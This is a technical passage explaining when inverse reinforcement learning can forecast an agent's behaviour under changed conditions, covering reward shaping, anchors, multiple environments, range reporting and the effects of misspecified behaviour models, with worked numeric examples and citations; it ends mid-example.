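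In economics, a counterfactual is a forecast about conditions that differ from the record, and it is identified if every reward that fits the record gives the same forecast. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, stress that a counterfactual can be identified even when the model behind it is not. So before trying to determine which reward is correct, a forecaster should check whether the choice of reward changes the forecast.

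### Which forecasts survive

Take a softmax agent whose temperature is known. Any two rewards in its feasible set differ by a shaping term,

F(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, adding F lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s), so the odds between actions don't change. This remains true after several kinds of change:

- If the analyst adds a known amount to the reward of any action, the two rewards still differ by F.
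- If an action disappears, the Q-values of the remaining actions still differ by the same Φ(s).
- If the temperature changes to another known value, equal shifts in the Q-values still cancel.
- If every reward doubles, F doubles too, which is the same as shaping with a potential of 2Φ.

New dynamics P′ break the argument, because F still contains the old probabilities. An analyst who uses the shaped reward then makes the same forecast as someone who uses the true reward plus an error of

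γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

In the roadworks example, the potential of a jam was −15, so the error in the highway's reward is 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.5) × (−15) = 4.05. This equals the gap between the true Q-value of −16.75 and the forecast of −12.7. If the chance of the same jam had risen equally on both roads, the errors would have cancelled at the junction.

Changing the discount factor from γ to γ′ produces a similar error, (γ − γ′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′). Multiplying one action's reward by κ produces an error of (κ − 1)F(s, a) for that action only.

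The table applies these changes to the driver at the junction, with a temperature of 1 and a back-street reward of −14. The true reward is −10 for the highway, −15 for the exit from a jam and −30 for waiting. The shaped reward is −12.7 for the highway, 0 for the exit and −15 for waiting.

| Change | Highway use, true reward | Highway use, shaped reward | Do all shaped rewards agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
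| None | 79% | 79% | Yes |
| Toll of 2 on the highway | 33% | 33% | Yes |
| Exit closed | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Temperature doubled | 66% | 66% | Yes |
| Exit costs 12 more | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Exit costs 80% more | 30% | 79% | Not in general |
| Chance of a jam rises to 0.5 | 6% | 79% | Not in general |
| Discount factor falls to 0.5 | 92% | 79% | Not in general |

The two rows in which the exit penalty increases describe the same event. The true penalty is 15, so an 80% increase adds 12, but the penalty under the shaped reward is zero, so an 80% increase adds nothing. A forecaster who knows the size of the increase in the agent's own units can therefore make a forecast that someone who knows only the percentage cannot.

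The same applies to new options. Suppose the city opens a second exit from the jam. If the analyst knows that it is 5 units better than the old one, both rewards imply that the driver will use the highway on 90% of mornings. If the analyst knows only that its reward is −10, the shaped reward makes the new exit look worse than the old one, and the forecast under that reward stays at 79%.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a general framework for such questions that covers changes in the available choices and non-additive changes in payoffs. They apply it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' land use, and in each case find that only some counterfactuals are identified. By the argument above, one could forecast the effect of a fixed entry subsidy without knowing the cost of entry, but not the effect of a subsidy that pays a tenth of that cost.

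Van der Laan and colleagues prove the result for removed actions and changed temperatures, such as when a platform drops an option or a clinic restricts its treatments. Their result means that the effect of removing an action can be forecast by taking the log-policy reward, deleting the action and solving the MDP again. For the driver, the log-policy reward is −0.24 for the highway, −1.54 for the back street, almost 0 for the exit and −15 for waiting. With the exit closed, the highway's Q-value is −0.24 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−15) = −2.94. This is 1.4 below the back street's, which gives the 20% in the table.

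The recipe assumes that the analyst knows the probability of every action, including rare ones. This driver would wait out only about one jam in 3.3 million. An analyst who has watched 100 jams and never seen the driver wait can conclude, with 95% confidence, that waiting is at least 3.5 worse than leaving. From that, the analyst can forecast only that the probability of taking the highway once the exit closes is at most 66%, a limit far above 20%.

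The table holds for both kinds of softmax agent, though the analyst must still know which kind it is. The analyst can make fewer reliable forecasts for an optimal agent, because its record also leaves open how much worse the unused actions are. Back-street costs of 14 and 20 both fit a driver who always takes the highway, but a highway toll of 2 makes the driver switch only if the cost is 14.

### Fixing the reward of one action

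If a forecast falls in the lower part of the table, the analyst needs something beyond the record. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. A softmax record leaves one number undetermined for each state, so one known reward per state is exactly enough. If a_s is the anchor action in state s, the formula for the feasible set gives

V(s) = r(s, a_s) − T log π(a_s | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a_s) V(s′)

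Only the values are unknown, and with a discount factor below 1 the equations have a single solution. The analyst then puts these values back into the formula to find every other reward.

Suppose the driver's anchors are the back street at −14 and the exit at −15. The driver takes the back street on 21.4% of mornings, so the value of the junction is −14 − log 0.214 = −12.46. The driver almost always takes the exit from a jam, so the value of a jam is −15. The highway's reward is then log 0.786 − 12.46 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 15 = −10, which is correct.

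Anchors make sense when an action plausibly has no immediate payoff, such as staying out of a market. But Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong forecasts, even though the model fits the record perfectly. If the analyst assumes that leaving a jam has zero reward, the model recovers the shaped reward from the table, and the forecast for the roadworks is 79% instead of 6%. In this example, each unit of error in the exit's reward moves the highway's forecast Q-value by 0.27, which is the discount factor times the change in the chance of a jam. A wrong anchor therefore does little harm if the dynamics barely change, and it doesn't affect the forecasts in the upper part of the table.

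Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough for the analyst to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, without knowing the reward of any single action. The analyst could get that average from a separate dataset of recorded rewards, which is safer than assuming it is zero.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another restriction is that the agent cares about where it is and not about what it does there. If so, two actions in the same state earn the same immediate reward, and the odds between them depend only on where they lead:

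T log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

In the two-door example, the agent went left 73% of the time, through a door that led to room X. If the reward is state-only, the agent can't prefer the left door itself, so room X must be worth 1 more than room Y. The forecast after someone swaps the rooms is that the agent will go left 27% of the time, which is correct.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), made this idea prominent. One program learns to imitate the demonstrator while another learns to tell the imitator's behavior from the demonstrator's. The second program's score combines a reward that depends on the state with a shaping term that captures the rest. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Fu and colleagues added such assumptions because they found that the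 log-policy reward could fail in new environments.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a test in which a reward learned from a simulated four-legged "ant" was used to train an ant with two disabled legs, which had to find a new way of moving. A reward that depended only on the state taught the disabled ant to move forward, while one that also depended on actions did not. The test measured how well the disabled ant performed the task, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the reward would forecast a particular ant's movements.

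Cao and colleagues later found that Fu and colleagues had been imprecise about when the method recovers the reward. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When each action has only one possible outcome, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. They extend this result to uncertain outcomes when the agent has enough sufficiently different actions.

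A delivery driver who always alternates between depots and customers fails this condition. The driver's choices show how customers compare with each other and how depots compare with each other, but the driver never chooses between a depot and a customer. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every depot and subtracting 10 from that of every customer would leave the recorded choices unchanged. If the company starts to allow trips from one customer straight to the next, the forecast will depend on the size of this offset, which the record does not determine.

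The main problem with the restriction is that it may be false. Taxi drivers who dislike sharp turns, for example, care about actions as well as places. Suppose that in the two-door example the agent values room X at only 0.5 more than room Y and the left door at 0.5 more than the right. It still goes left 73% of the time, so the analyst who assumes a state-only reward forecasts that it will go left 27% of the time after the swap, when it actually does so 50% of the time.

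Larger environments offer a partial check on whether reward depends only on the state, because they give more equations than unknown values. If two halls lead to the same two rooms, a state-only reward requires the same odds of choosing room X in both. If an agent chooses X 73% of the time in one hall and 50% in the other, its reward must depend on something besides the state. When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to satisfying the equations.

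### Watching the agent in several environments

An analyst can avoid guessing what the agent cares about by watching it in more than one environment. In the two-door example, let ℓ be how much more the left door is worth than the right, and let d be how much more room X is worth than room Y. Before the swap, the agent goes left 73% of the time, so

ℓ + d = 1

After the swap, the left door leads to Y, so the log-odds of going left are ℓ − d. If the agent now goes left 27% of the time,

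ℓ − d = −1

The solution is ℓ = 0 and d = 1, so the agent cares only about the rooms. If it had gone left 50% of the time after the swap, ℓ and d would both be 0.5, and if it had stayed at 73%, d would be 0. Once the analyst knows both numbers, they can forecast how the agent will behave after other changes. If the left door leads to X with probability 0.7 and to Y otherwise, and the right door does the reverse, the log-odds of going left are ℓ + 0.4d = 0.4, so the analyst forecasts that the agent will go left 60% of the time.

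Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum causal entropy agents. In each environment, the policy determines the reward apart from the values of the states. If the reward is the same in both environments, then for every state and action

T log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = T log π̃(a | s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′)

where the tilde marks the second environment. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and only 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Observing two agents with the same reward and different discount factors can also be enough.

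Rolland and colleagues (2022) express "enough" as a rank condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rank of a system of equations is the number of independent equations in it. Adding a constant to every reward never affects the policy, so data can determine at most 2n − 1 of the 2n unknowns. The condition is that the rank equals 2n − 1.

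The same condition shows the risk of forecasting from one environment to another. If the pair satisfies it, any two rewards that fit the first environment and differ by more than a constant imply different policies in the second. So the second environments from which an analyst would learn most about the reward are also ones where the first record alone can't determine the forecast. A forecaster with records from two environments doesn't need to identify the reward fully to predict behavior in a third, because the rewards that fit both records only have to imply the same policy there.

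With limited data, a change to the environment can satisfy the rank condition and still leave the estimate of d imprecise. Suppose the analyst sees 100 choices before the room swap and 100 after it. A 95% confidence interval for d then runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. Now suppose that, instead of the swap, each door is changed to lead to its usual room only 90% of the time. The rank is the same, but the log-odds change by only 0.2d, and the interval runs from about −2 to 4. The analyst would need nearly 100 times as much data to match the swap's precision.

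*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition cannot guarantee a transferable reward when the analyst has only a sample of behaviour. The paper instead measures how much two sets of dynamics differ, using the angles between the spaces of shaping terms that each allows. Two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and one can be enough if the dynamics later change only slightly.

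Amin and Singh consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and an analyst who can choose the environments. An analyst who can set the dynamics freely can recover the reward, up to its scale and an added constant, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically, unless the agent has no preferences. If the analyst must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best possible strategy.

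A few experiments can be enough because each answer halves the range in which a state's reward can lie. If the worst state's reward is set to 0 and the best state's to 1, a third state's reward can be estimated by offering the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent prefers the third state to an even gamble, that state's reward is at least 0.5, and the next gamble can have a 75% chance of the best state. Ten answers narrow the range to about 0.001. But if the agent makes a mistake on the first question, the search continues in the wrong half, and no later answer of this kind can correct it.

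A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. Suppose that on some visits the agent in the hall knows that time will run out as soon as it passes through a door, before it gains anything from the room. Its choices on those visits depend only on the doors, so the analyst can infer ℓ from them. Cao and colleagues prove that if a reward does not change over time, behaviour at different distances from a known deadline can determine it up to a constant. The analyst must know what the agent gains at the deadline and observe many repeated episodes, and the agent's actions must lead to varied enough paths.

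These methods also work only if the agent notices each change. An agent that has not noticed the room swap will go left 73% of the time, like an agent that only likes the left door. The analyst will infer that the agent doesn't care about the rooms, and the next forecast will be wrong once the agent finds out about the swap.

### Choosing one reward from many

Without further information, most IRL methods choose one reward and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli call these "best-case" methods because they work well only if the chosen reward happens to be close enough to the true one.

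*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a cautious alternative. The analyst finds the most each policy could lose under any reward in the feasible set, then chooses the policy for which that loss is smallest. The feasible set must be bounded, because otherwise the worst loss can be infinite. Suppose each door and each room has a reward between −1 and 1. After the swap, going left could then be anything from 3 better to 3 worse than going right. A policy that tosses a coin loses at most 1.5 on average, and every other policy could lose more.

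Unlike a best-case method, this worst-case method also shows how much loss the ambiguity could cause. If a possible loss of 1.5 is too much, the analyst needs more data. However, the answer depends on the chosen bounds, and the worst reward is generally hard to compute.

Average-case methods, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, give each reward a weight and minimise the average loss by planning with the average reward. One standard prior is uniform, giving equal weight to every reward function whose values lie within fixed limits. In the two-door example, the feasible set is symmetric between doors and rooms, so the average reward under this prior has ℓ = d = 0.5. Under this average reward, going left and going right are equally good after the swap.

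A uniform prior over rewards favours some policies over others. Suppose an agent can go left to outcome A, or right to a choice between outcomes B and C. If the three rewards are independent and uniform, each outcome is the best one with probability 1/3. Before seeing the agent act, an analyst who assumes it is optimal therefore predicts that it will go right with probability 2/3. A policy also specifies whether the agent would choose B or C if it went right, so there are four policies. The two that go right have a probability of 1/3 each, and the two that go left have 1/6 each.

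In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli treat this as a bias, because it assumes knowledge the analyst does not have. Their alternative prior is uniform over rewards that keep state values and the losses from inferior actions within limits. It gives equal weight to every deterministic policy of an optimal agent, and to every softmax policy whose probabilities are not too small. But this equal weighting holds only in the recorded environment. They note that the same prior may favour some policies in a new environment, where the forecast has to apply.

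Giving every policy equal weight is not always a better starting point for a forecast either. An analyst with no reason to rank A, B and C would sensibly expect the agent to go right more often, since two of the three outcomes are on the right. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior as a mathematical device for choosing a policy and do not claim that agents' rewards follow it.

### The reward centroid

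Lazzati and Metelli call the average of all the fitting rewards under this new prior the centroid. It is the observed policy written as a reward. The limits on the undetermined values V(s) are symmetric around zero, so these values average to zero and leave only the part of the reward that the policy determines. For a maximum causal entropy agent, that part is the log-policy reward. The other two behaviour models have similar centroids.

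In the two-door example, the left door is worth 1 more than the right under the centroid reward, and the rooms are equally good. A planner that maximises this reward always goes left after the swap, although the right door is better under the agent's true reward. The uniform prior over rewards gave a tie here, so the choice between two seemingly neutral priors changes the prediction.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show a similar tendency. They used a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent could move in four directions or stay put. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left, and in some simulations they also closed off cells. The policies they obtained from the centroids tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them. These policies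 closely resembled ones designed to match the expert's recorded states and actions as nearly as the new grid allowed.

Whether that is a good forecast depends on why the expert moved right. An expert who wanted to reach a particular cell would learn to press the opposite button, but one who pressed buttons from habit would not. The simulations compared the centroid's policies with policies that mimic the expert, not with the behaviour of an expert whose reward was known, so they cannot show how accurately the centroid would forecast behaviour.

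Lazzati and Metelli also want a policy to deploy, which they judge by how much reward it would earn by the expert's standards, whereas a forecaster wants the probability of what the agent will do. The average reward is the right basis for choosing a policy but generally not for forecasting. Suppose two rewards in the two-door example are equally likely, one with d = 1 and one with d = −1. They give forecasts of 27% and 95% for going left after the swap, so the probability of going left is their average, 61%. The average reward has d = 0 and gives a forecast of 73%, while a policy chosen to maximize that reward would go left every time.

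### Reporting a range

A forecaster can report the lowest and highest forecasts that the feasible set allows instead of choosing a single reward. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops this approach for economic models. It derives the tightest possible bounds on counterfactual behaviour and on outcomes such as a policy's average effect on welfare. When the outcome is a single number, the possible answers form an interval whose two ends the analyst can compute. The paper also provides a way to account for sampling error.

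Without further restrictions, the range can be too wide to use. In the two-door example, it runs from 0% to 100%. Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 narrows it only to 5% to 95%. If the analyst assumes that the agent likes room X at least as much as room Y, and the left door at least as much as the right, the range is 27% to 73%. This range still does not show which door the agent will prefer, but it rules out a near-certain forecast in either direction.

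Rough knowledge of one reward can narrow the range much more. Suppose the analyst of the roadworks knows that the back street costs 14 but knows only that leaving a jam costs between 10 and 20. Let x be the cost of leaving. To match the driver's 79% use of the highway, the highway's Q-value before the roadworks must be −12.7, and after them it is

−12.7 − 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2) × x = −12.7 − 0.27x

This lies between −15.4 and −18.1, so the driver will use the highway on 2% to 20% of mornings. The analyst cannot recover the driver's exact reward, but every value in the range implies that the driver will usually take the back street. If the analyst needs a single figure, the midpoint of 11% minimizes the worst-case error, which is the criterion Lazzati and Metelli use. That forecast will be wrong by at most 9 percentage points if the driver follows a softmax policy at the assumed temperature.

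## When the agent's mistakes follow a pattern

The forecast that the driver will use the highway on 2% to 20% of mornings assumes that the driver's mistakes are random and that better actions are always more common than worse ones. Real mistakes are often more regular. Someone who misreads a map may take the same wrong turn every day. An analyst who assumes an optimal or softmax agent can explain a repeated action only by inferring that the agent likes the result, and later forecasts rely on that mistaken inference.

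Random mistakes usually do less damage. Suppose the agent in the hall prefers room X to room Y by 1, follows a softmax policy at a temperature of 1 and knows that the left door leads to X. On a fifth of its visits it is distracted and picks a door by tossing a coin. It therefore reaches X on 68% of all visits instead of 73%, and the analyst infers that X is better by 0.78. The analyst underestimates the preference but correctly infers that the agent prefers X. If the distractions stop, the analyst's forecast of how often the agent reaches X will be too low by only about 5 percentage points.

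### False beliefs about the environment

Now suppose the agent is never distracted but is wrong about the doors. It believes the left door leads to X, but that door leads to Y, so the agent goes left on 73% of visits and ends up in Y. The analyst knows where the doors lead, assumes the agent does too, and assumes the reward depends only on the room. The only reward that fits makes Y worth 1 more than X. When someone labels the doors, the analyst forecasts that the agent will go to Y on 73% of visits. It goes there on 27%, so a guess of 50% made without watching the agent would have been more accurate.

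Y's true advantage is −1, but a longer record only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong value. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44 after 100 visits and from 0.96 to 1.04 after 10,000.

A belief can also be partly wrong. Let p be the true probability that the left door leads to X and the right door to Y, rather than the reverse, and let q be the probability that the agent assigns to this. If X is worth d more than Y, the agent's log-odds of going left are (2q − 1)d. The analyst attributes them to the true probabilities and infers a difference of

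d × (2q − 1)/(2p − 1)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the analyst infers 75% of the true difference. With p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, the inferred preference has the right size but the wrong sign, although the belief is wrong by only two percentage points. In that case the agent goes left on 49.5% of visits, and the analyst would need about 38,000 visits to distinguish this from 50%. With fewer visits, the analyst would at least see from the wide confidence interval that the estimate is uncertain.

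*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats some apparently poor behaviour as sensible under the agent's wrong model of the dynamics, and infers that model from the agent's actions.

### Plans that the agent does not keep

The methods described so far use exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Many behavioural studies suggest that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits one step later 30, and going home at any point 0. With k = 1,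 the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining seems worthwhile. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a preference in this way. With any other kind, the analyst has to decide how the agent deals with the reversal. Skalse and Abate define a resolute agent, which keeps to its original plan and exercises; a naive agent, which joins expecting to exercise and then goes home; and a sophisticated agent, which foresees that it would go home and never joins.

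An analyst who assumes an optimal agent with exponential discounting will misread the naive agent. The agent buys a gym membership and doesn't use it, so the analyst must infer that, for the agent, buying one and not using it is at least as good as going straight home. If the gym closed its exercise rooms but kept selling memberships, the agent would stop buying them, because it only buys them to exercise. The analyst would have no reason to expect this change.

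The sophisticated agent is even harder to forecast. Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces members to exercise. The contract is worth 1 at the start, so the sophisticated agent signs it. But an agent with exponential discounting never gains from losing an option. Whatever reward and discount factor the analyst infers from the sophisticated agent's refusal to join, the contract can't be better than the membership the agent turned down, so the analyst has no reason to forecast that the agent will sign.

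Knowing how the agent discounts doesn't remove the ambiguity in its reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy of a naive or sophisticated softmax agent determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping. If the analyst then plans with a different discount function, rewards that fitted equally well can imply different behaviour. This happens in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps if the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. It can also happen when those weights match. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both give the next step a weight of 1/2, but they give the step after it 1/3 and 1/4. For any such pair, there is an environment in which the observed behaviour doesn't determine the policy under the second function. So in general, an analyst can't use a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour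 to predict what the same person would do with exponential discounting.

### Distorted attitudes to risk

The Bellman equation weights each outcome by its probability, so it describes an agent that is neutral about risk. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) note that people tend to prefer a certain 100 dollars to an 80% chance of 130 dollars, although the gamble is worth 104 dollars on average. A softmax model can't explain this preference as noise, because at every temperature it gives the certain 100 dollars a probability below 50%. Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort probabilities and count losses more heavily than gains. In their user studies, it predicted people's suboptimal choices more accurately than a softmax model did.

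Distorted probabilities also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the driver at the junction treats the 0.2 chance of a jam as if it were 0.3. The driver values the highway at −10 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 15 = −14.05, just below the back street's −14, and uses it on 49% of mornings. An analyst who knows the rewards for the two roads and assumes the driver uses the true probability will infer that the penalty for leaving a jam is 22.5 instead of 15. Roadworks then raise the chance of a jam to 0.5, which the driver treats as 0.45, since people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. The analyst forecasts that the driver will use the highway on 0.2% of mornings, but the driver uses it on 11%, because the inflated penalty fits the driver's choices when the chance of a jam is 0.2 but not when it is 0.5.

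### Information missing from the record

An agent can look mistaken because it knows something that the analyst doesn't. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who choose between two treatments by checking a patient's blood pressure. They give A when it is low and B when it is high, but the dataset doesn't include this measurement. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, an analyst might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the choices are mistakes. If the share of patients with low blood pressure later rises to 60%, the analyst will still forecast treatment A for 25% of patients, but the doctors will give it to 60%.

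Benac and colleagues tested ordinary IRL on simulated agents that moved around a plane. A hidden variable determined which way an agent turned at certain places. IRL predicted almost every action elsewhere, but only 59% to 68% of the actions at those places. In one version, the same hidden variable determined two turns, so each agent went either left twice or right twice. Knowing the first turn was enough to predict the second with certainty, but a policy based only on the recorded position can't take the first turn into account.

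They also used real records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care, where doctors could give a drug, fluids, both or neither. With all the recorded features, IRL matched 63% of the doctors' actions, compared with 55% when it had only the time. Even the full record may omit things the doctors knew, such as what they saw at the bedside.

Benac and colleagues then gave each patient's stay its own adjustment to the reward, the smallest that made the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. With all the features, this raised the match from 63% to 89%. But the method fits each adjustment to the same actions it then matches, so the result doesn't show how well it would predict the treatment of a new patient. The method is meant to estimate how much information is missing. The adjustments averaged 5.6 in size with all the features and 13.7 with only the time, as expected if the doctors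 used information in the features. This estimate assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal. An analyst who trusts the dataset more than the doctors could read the same adjustments as a measure of the doctors' mistakes.

### An agent that is still learning

A commuter who has just moved to a city doesn't yet know which route is better. The commuter takes route A on half of the first 100 days and on 90% of the next 100. Over all 200 days, A's share is 70%, so softmax at a temperature of 1 again gives a gap of 0.85 and a forecast of 46% after a toll of 1 on A. But the commuter made the early choices before comparing the routes. The last 100 days alone give a gap of 2.20 and a forecast of 77%.

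*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) measured this effect in simulations on a 5 × 5 grid with two goals and a hole. Each goal had one of five values, giving 25 possible rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that a learning agent had a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 trips. The earliest trips were the most misleading, which Giles and Chan see as support for the common practice of letting people practise a task before recording them. In most cases, an analyst who modelled the agent as learning did well even with the wrong settings for the learning rule.

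A learner can also reveal more than an expert if the analyst models the learning correctly. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer from its choices which fruit it likes. But if a learner gets an apple and then presses the same button more often, it probably likes apples. Giles and Chan also built an environment in which four rewards, related by potential shaping, all implied the same policy for an expert, so no amount of watching the expert could distinguish them. Watching a learner at a temperature of 0.2 identified the true reward.

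An analyst's guarantees depend on how the agent learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first consider "no-regret" learners, which may lose reward compared with the best fixed policy but whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An analyst can find good actions for such an agent by assuming that its latest action in each state is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total loss from this rule exceeds the learner's own loss by at most the number of states.

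No method can always recover the sizes of a no-regret learner's rewards. Suppose the agent always takes the first action. It has no regret whether that action is the only one worth anything or all the actions are equally good. Both cases produce the same behavior, so any answer the analyst gives will be wrong in at least one of them, and more data won't reduce the error. An analyst who watches a no-regret commuter can therefore learn which route is better, but not how large a toll would make the commuter switch.

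Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an agent that follows a softmax policy based on its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. The analyst can count how often the agent has taken each action and infer the differences in reward from the logarithms of those frequencies. The early mistakes remain in the count, but later choices come to outnumber them. If the new commuter continues to take A on 90% of days, A's share of the record rises from 70% after 200 days to 86% after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks towards zero if the agent learns fast enough and no action becomes too rare. They conjecture, but have not proved, a similar guarantee for the inferred policy, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

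### Which mistakes each behaviour model tolerates

Not every mismatch between the assumed and the actual behaviour leads to a bad reward. Let f be the behaviour model that the analyst assumes and g the rule that the agent really follows. Each turns a reward into a policy. If the agent's true reward is R, the analyst observes the policy g(R) and finds a reward R̂ for which

f(R̂) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to misspecification with g if R̂ is always equivalent to R. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the analyst would find an equivalent reward if f were correct. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. Both standards apply to the recorded environment.

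| Assumed behaviour model | Mismatches that leave the optimal policies unchanged | Mismatches that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None |
| Bayesian softmax | Any in which the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature |

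An analyst who uses the Bayesian softmax model will therefore correctly infer the best action in every state, even if the agent is ε-greedy. The forecast can still fail, as it did earlier, once that action is no longer available. An error in the temperature preserves the whole ranking of policies, but it can change the forecast considerably. The commuter's forecast after the toll was 24% at a temperature of 0.5 and 59% at a temperature of 2. Skalse and Abate's standards cover whether the inferred reward correctly shows which policies are better, but a forecaster also needs the right probabilities.

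Patterned mistakes often exceed the widest tolerance in the table because they make a worse action the most common one. The agent with the false belief usually takes the wrong door, and the driver who overestimates the risk of jams uses the better road on fewer than half of mornings.

### How far a small error can move the reward

Skalse and Abate found that a small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics is not guaranteed to lead to a reward with a similar ranking of policies, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, which means that their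 rankings are roughly unrelated. A small distance limits how much value someone could lose by choosing policies with one reward when the other is correct.

A behaviour model is then ε-robust to a mismatch if the inferred reward is never more than ε from the true one and the model meets the same side conditions as before. For both softmax models, Skalse and Abate show that the analyst's model is ε-robust to an agent's mistakes exactly when the agent always acts like a correctly modelled agent whose reward is at most ε from its own. In the two-door example, the distracted agent meets this criterion because it acts like an agent that prefers X by 0.78 instead of 1, and both rewards rank the policies in the same order. The agent with the false belief acts like one that prefers Y, so the distance is 1.

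They prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong at all, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. For the discount factor, this requires an environment in which actions affect the next state. In one of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. A reward of 1 for every rightward step gives this action an average reward of 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If leftward steps have the opposite rewards, the agent behaves identically in both cases. But an analyst who believes the grid is not slippery would regard the two rewards as opposites, because without slipping, moving right is better under the first and moving left is better under the second.

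These results describe the worst case, where one pair of extreme rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. For example, an error in the discount factor is multiplied by the potential in a shaping term, so a tiny error can matter only if the potential is huge. Suppose the analyst of the junction uses a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 and knows that the potential of a jam is at most 20 in size. With a 0.2 chance of a jam, the error in the highway's Q-value is at most 0.01 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.04, which barely affects the forecast. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, if the true reward meets the restriction.

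Skalse and Abate cite two experimental studies. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors can shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a wrong assumption about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper also shows that a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking when the agent is almost indifferent. A commuter who takes route A on 50.1% of days slightly prefers A, and one who takes it on 49.9% slightly prefers B, so the distance between their rewards is 1. This reversal has little effect on forecasts. At a temperature of 1, a toll of 1 on route A cuts its use to about 27% for both commuters.

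### When a better fit gives a worse reward

The machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued in the blog post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a model which predicts behaviour better can still be worse at inferring preferences. If so, choosing the behaviour model that best fits the record may not find the right one.

Suppose there are two halls, and the agent prefers room X to room Y by 1. In the first hall, the left door leads to X, and the agent knows it. In the second, the left door leads to Y, but the agent believes it leads to X. The agent visits the first hall 300 times and the second 100 times, and goes left 73% of the time in each.

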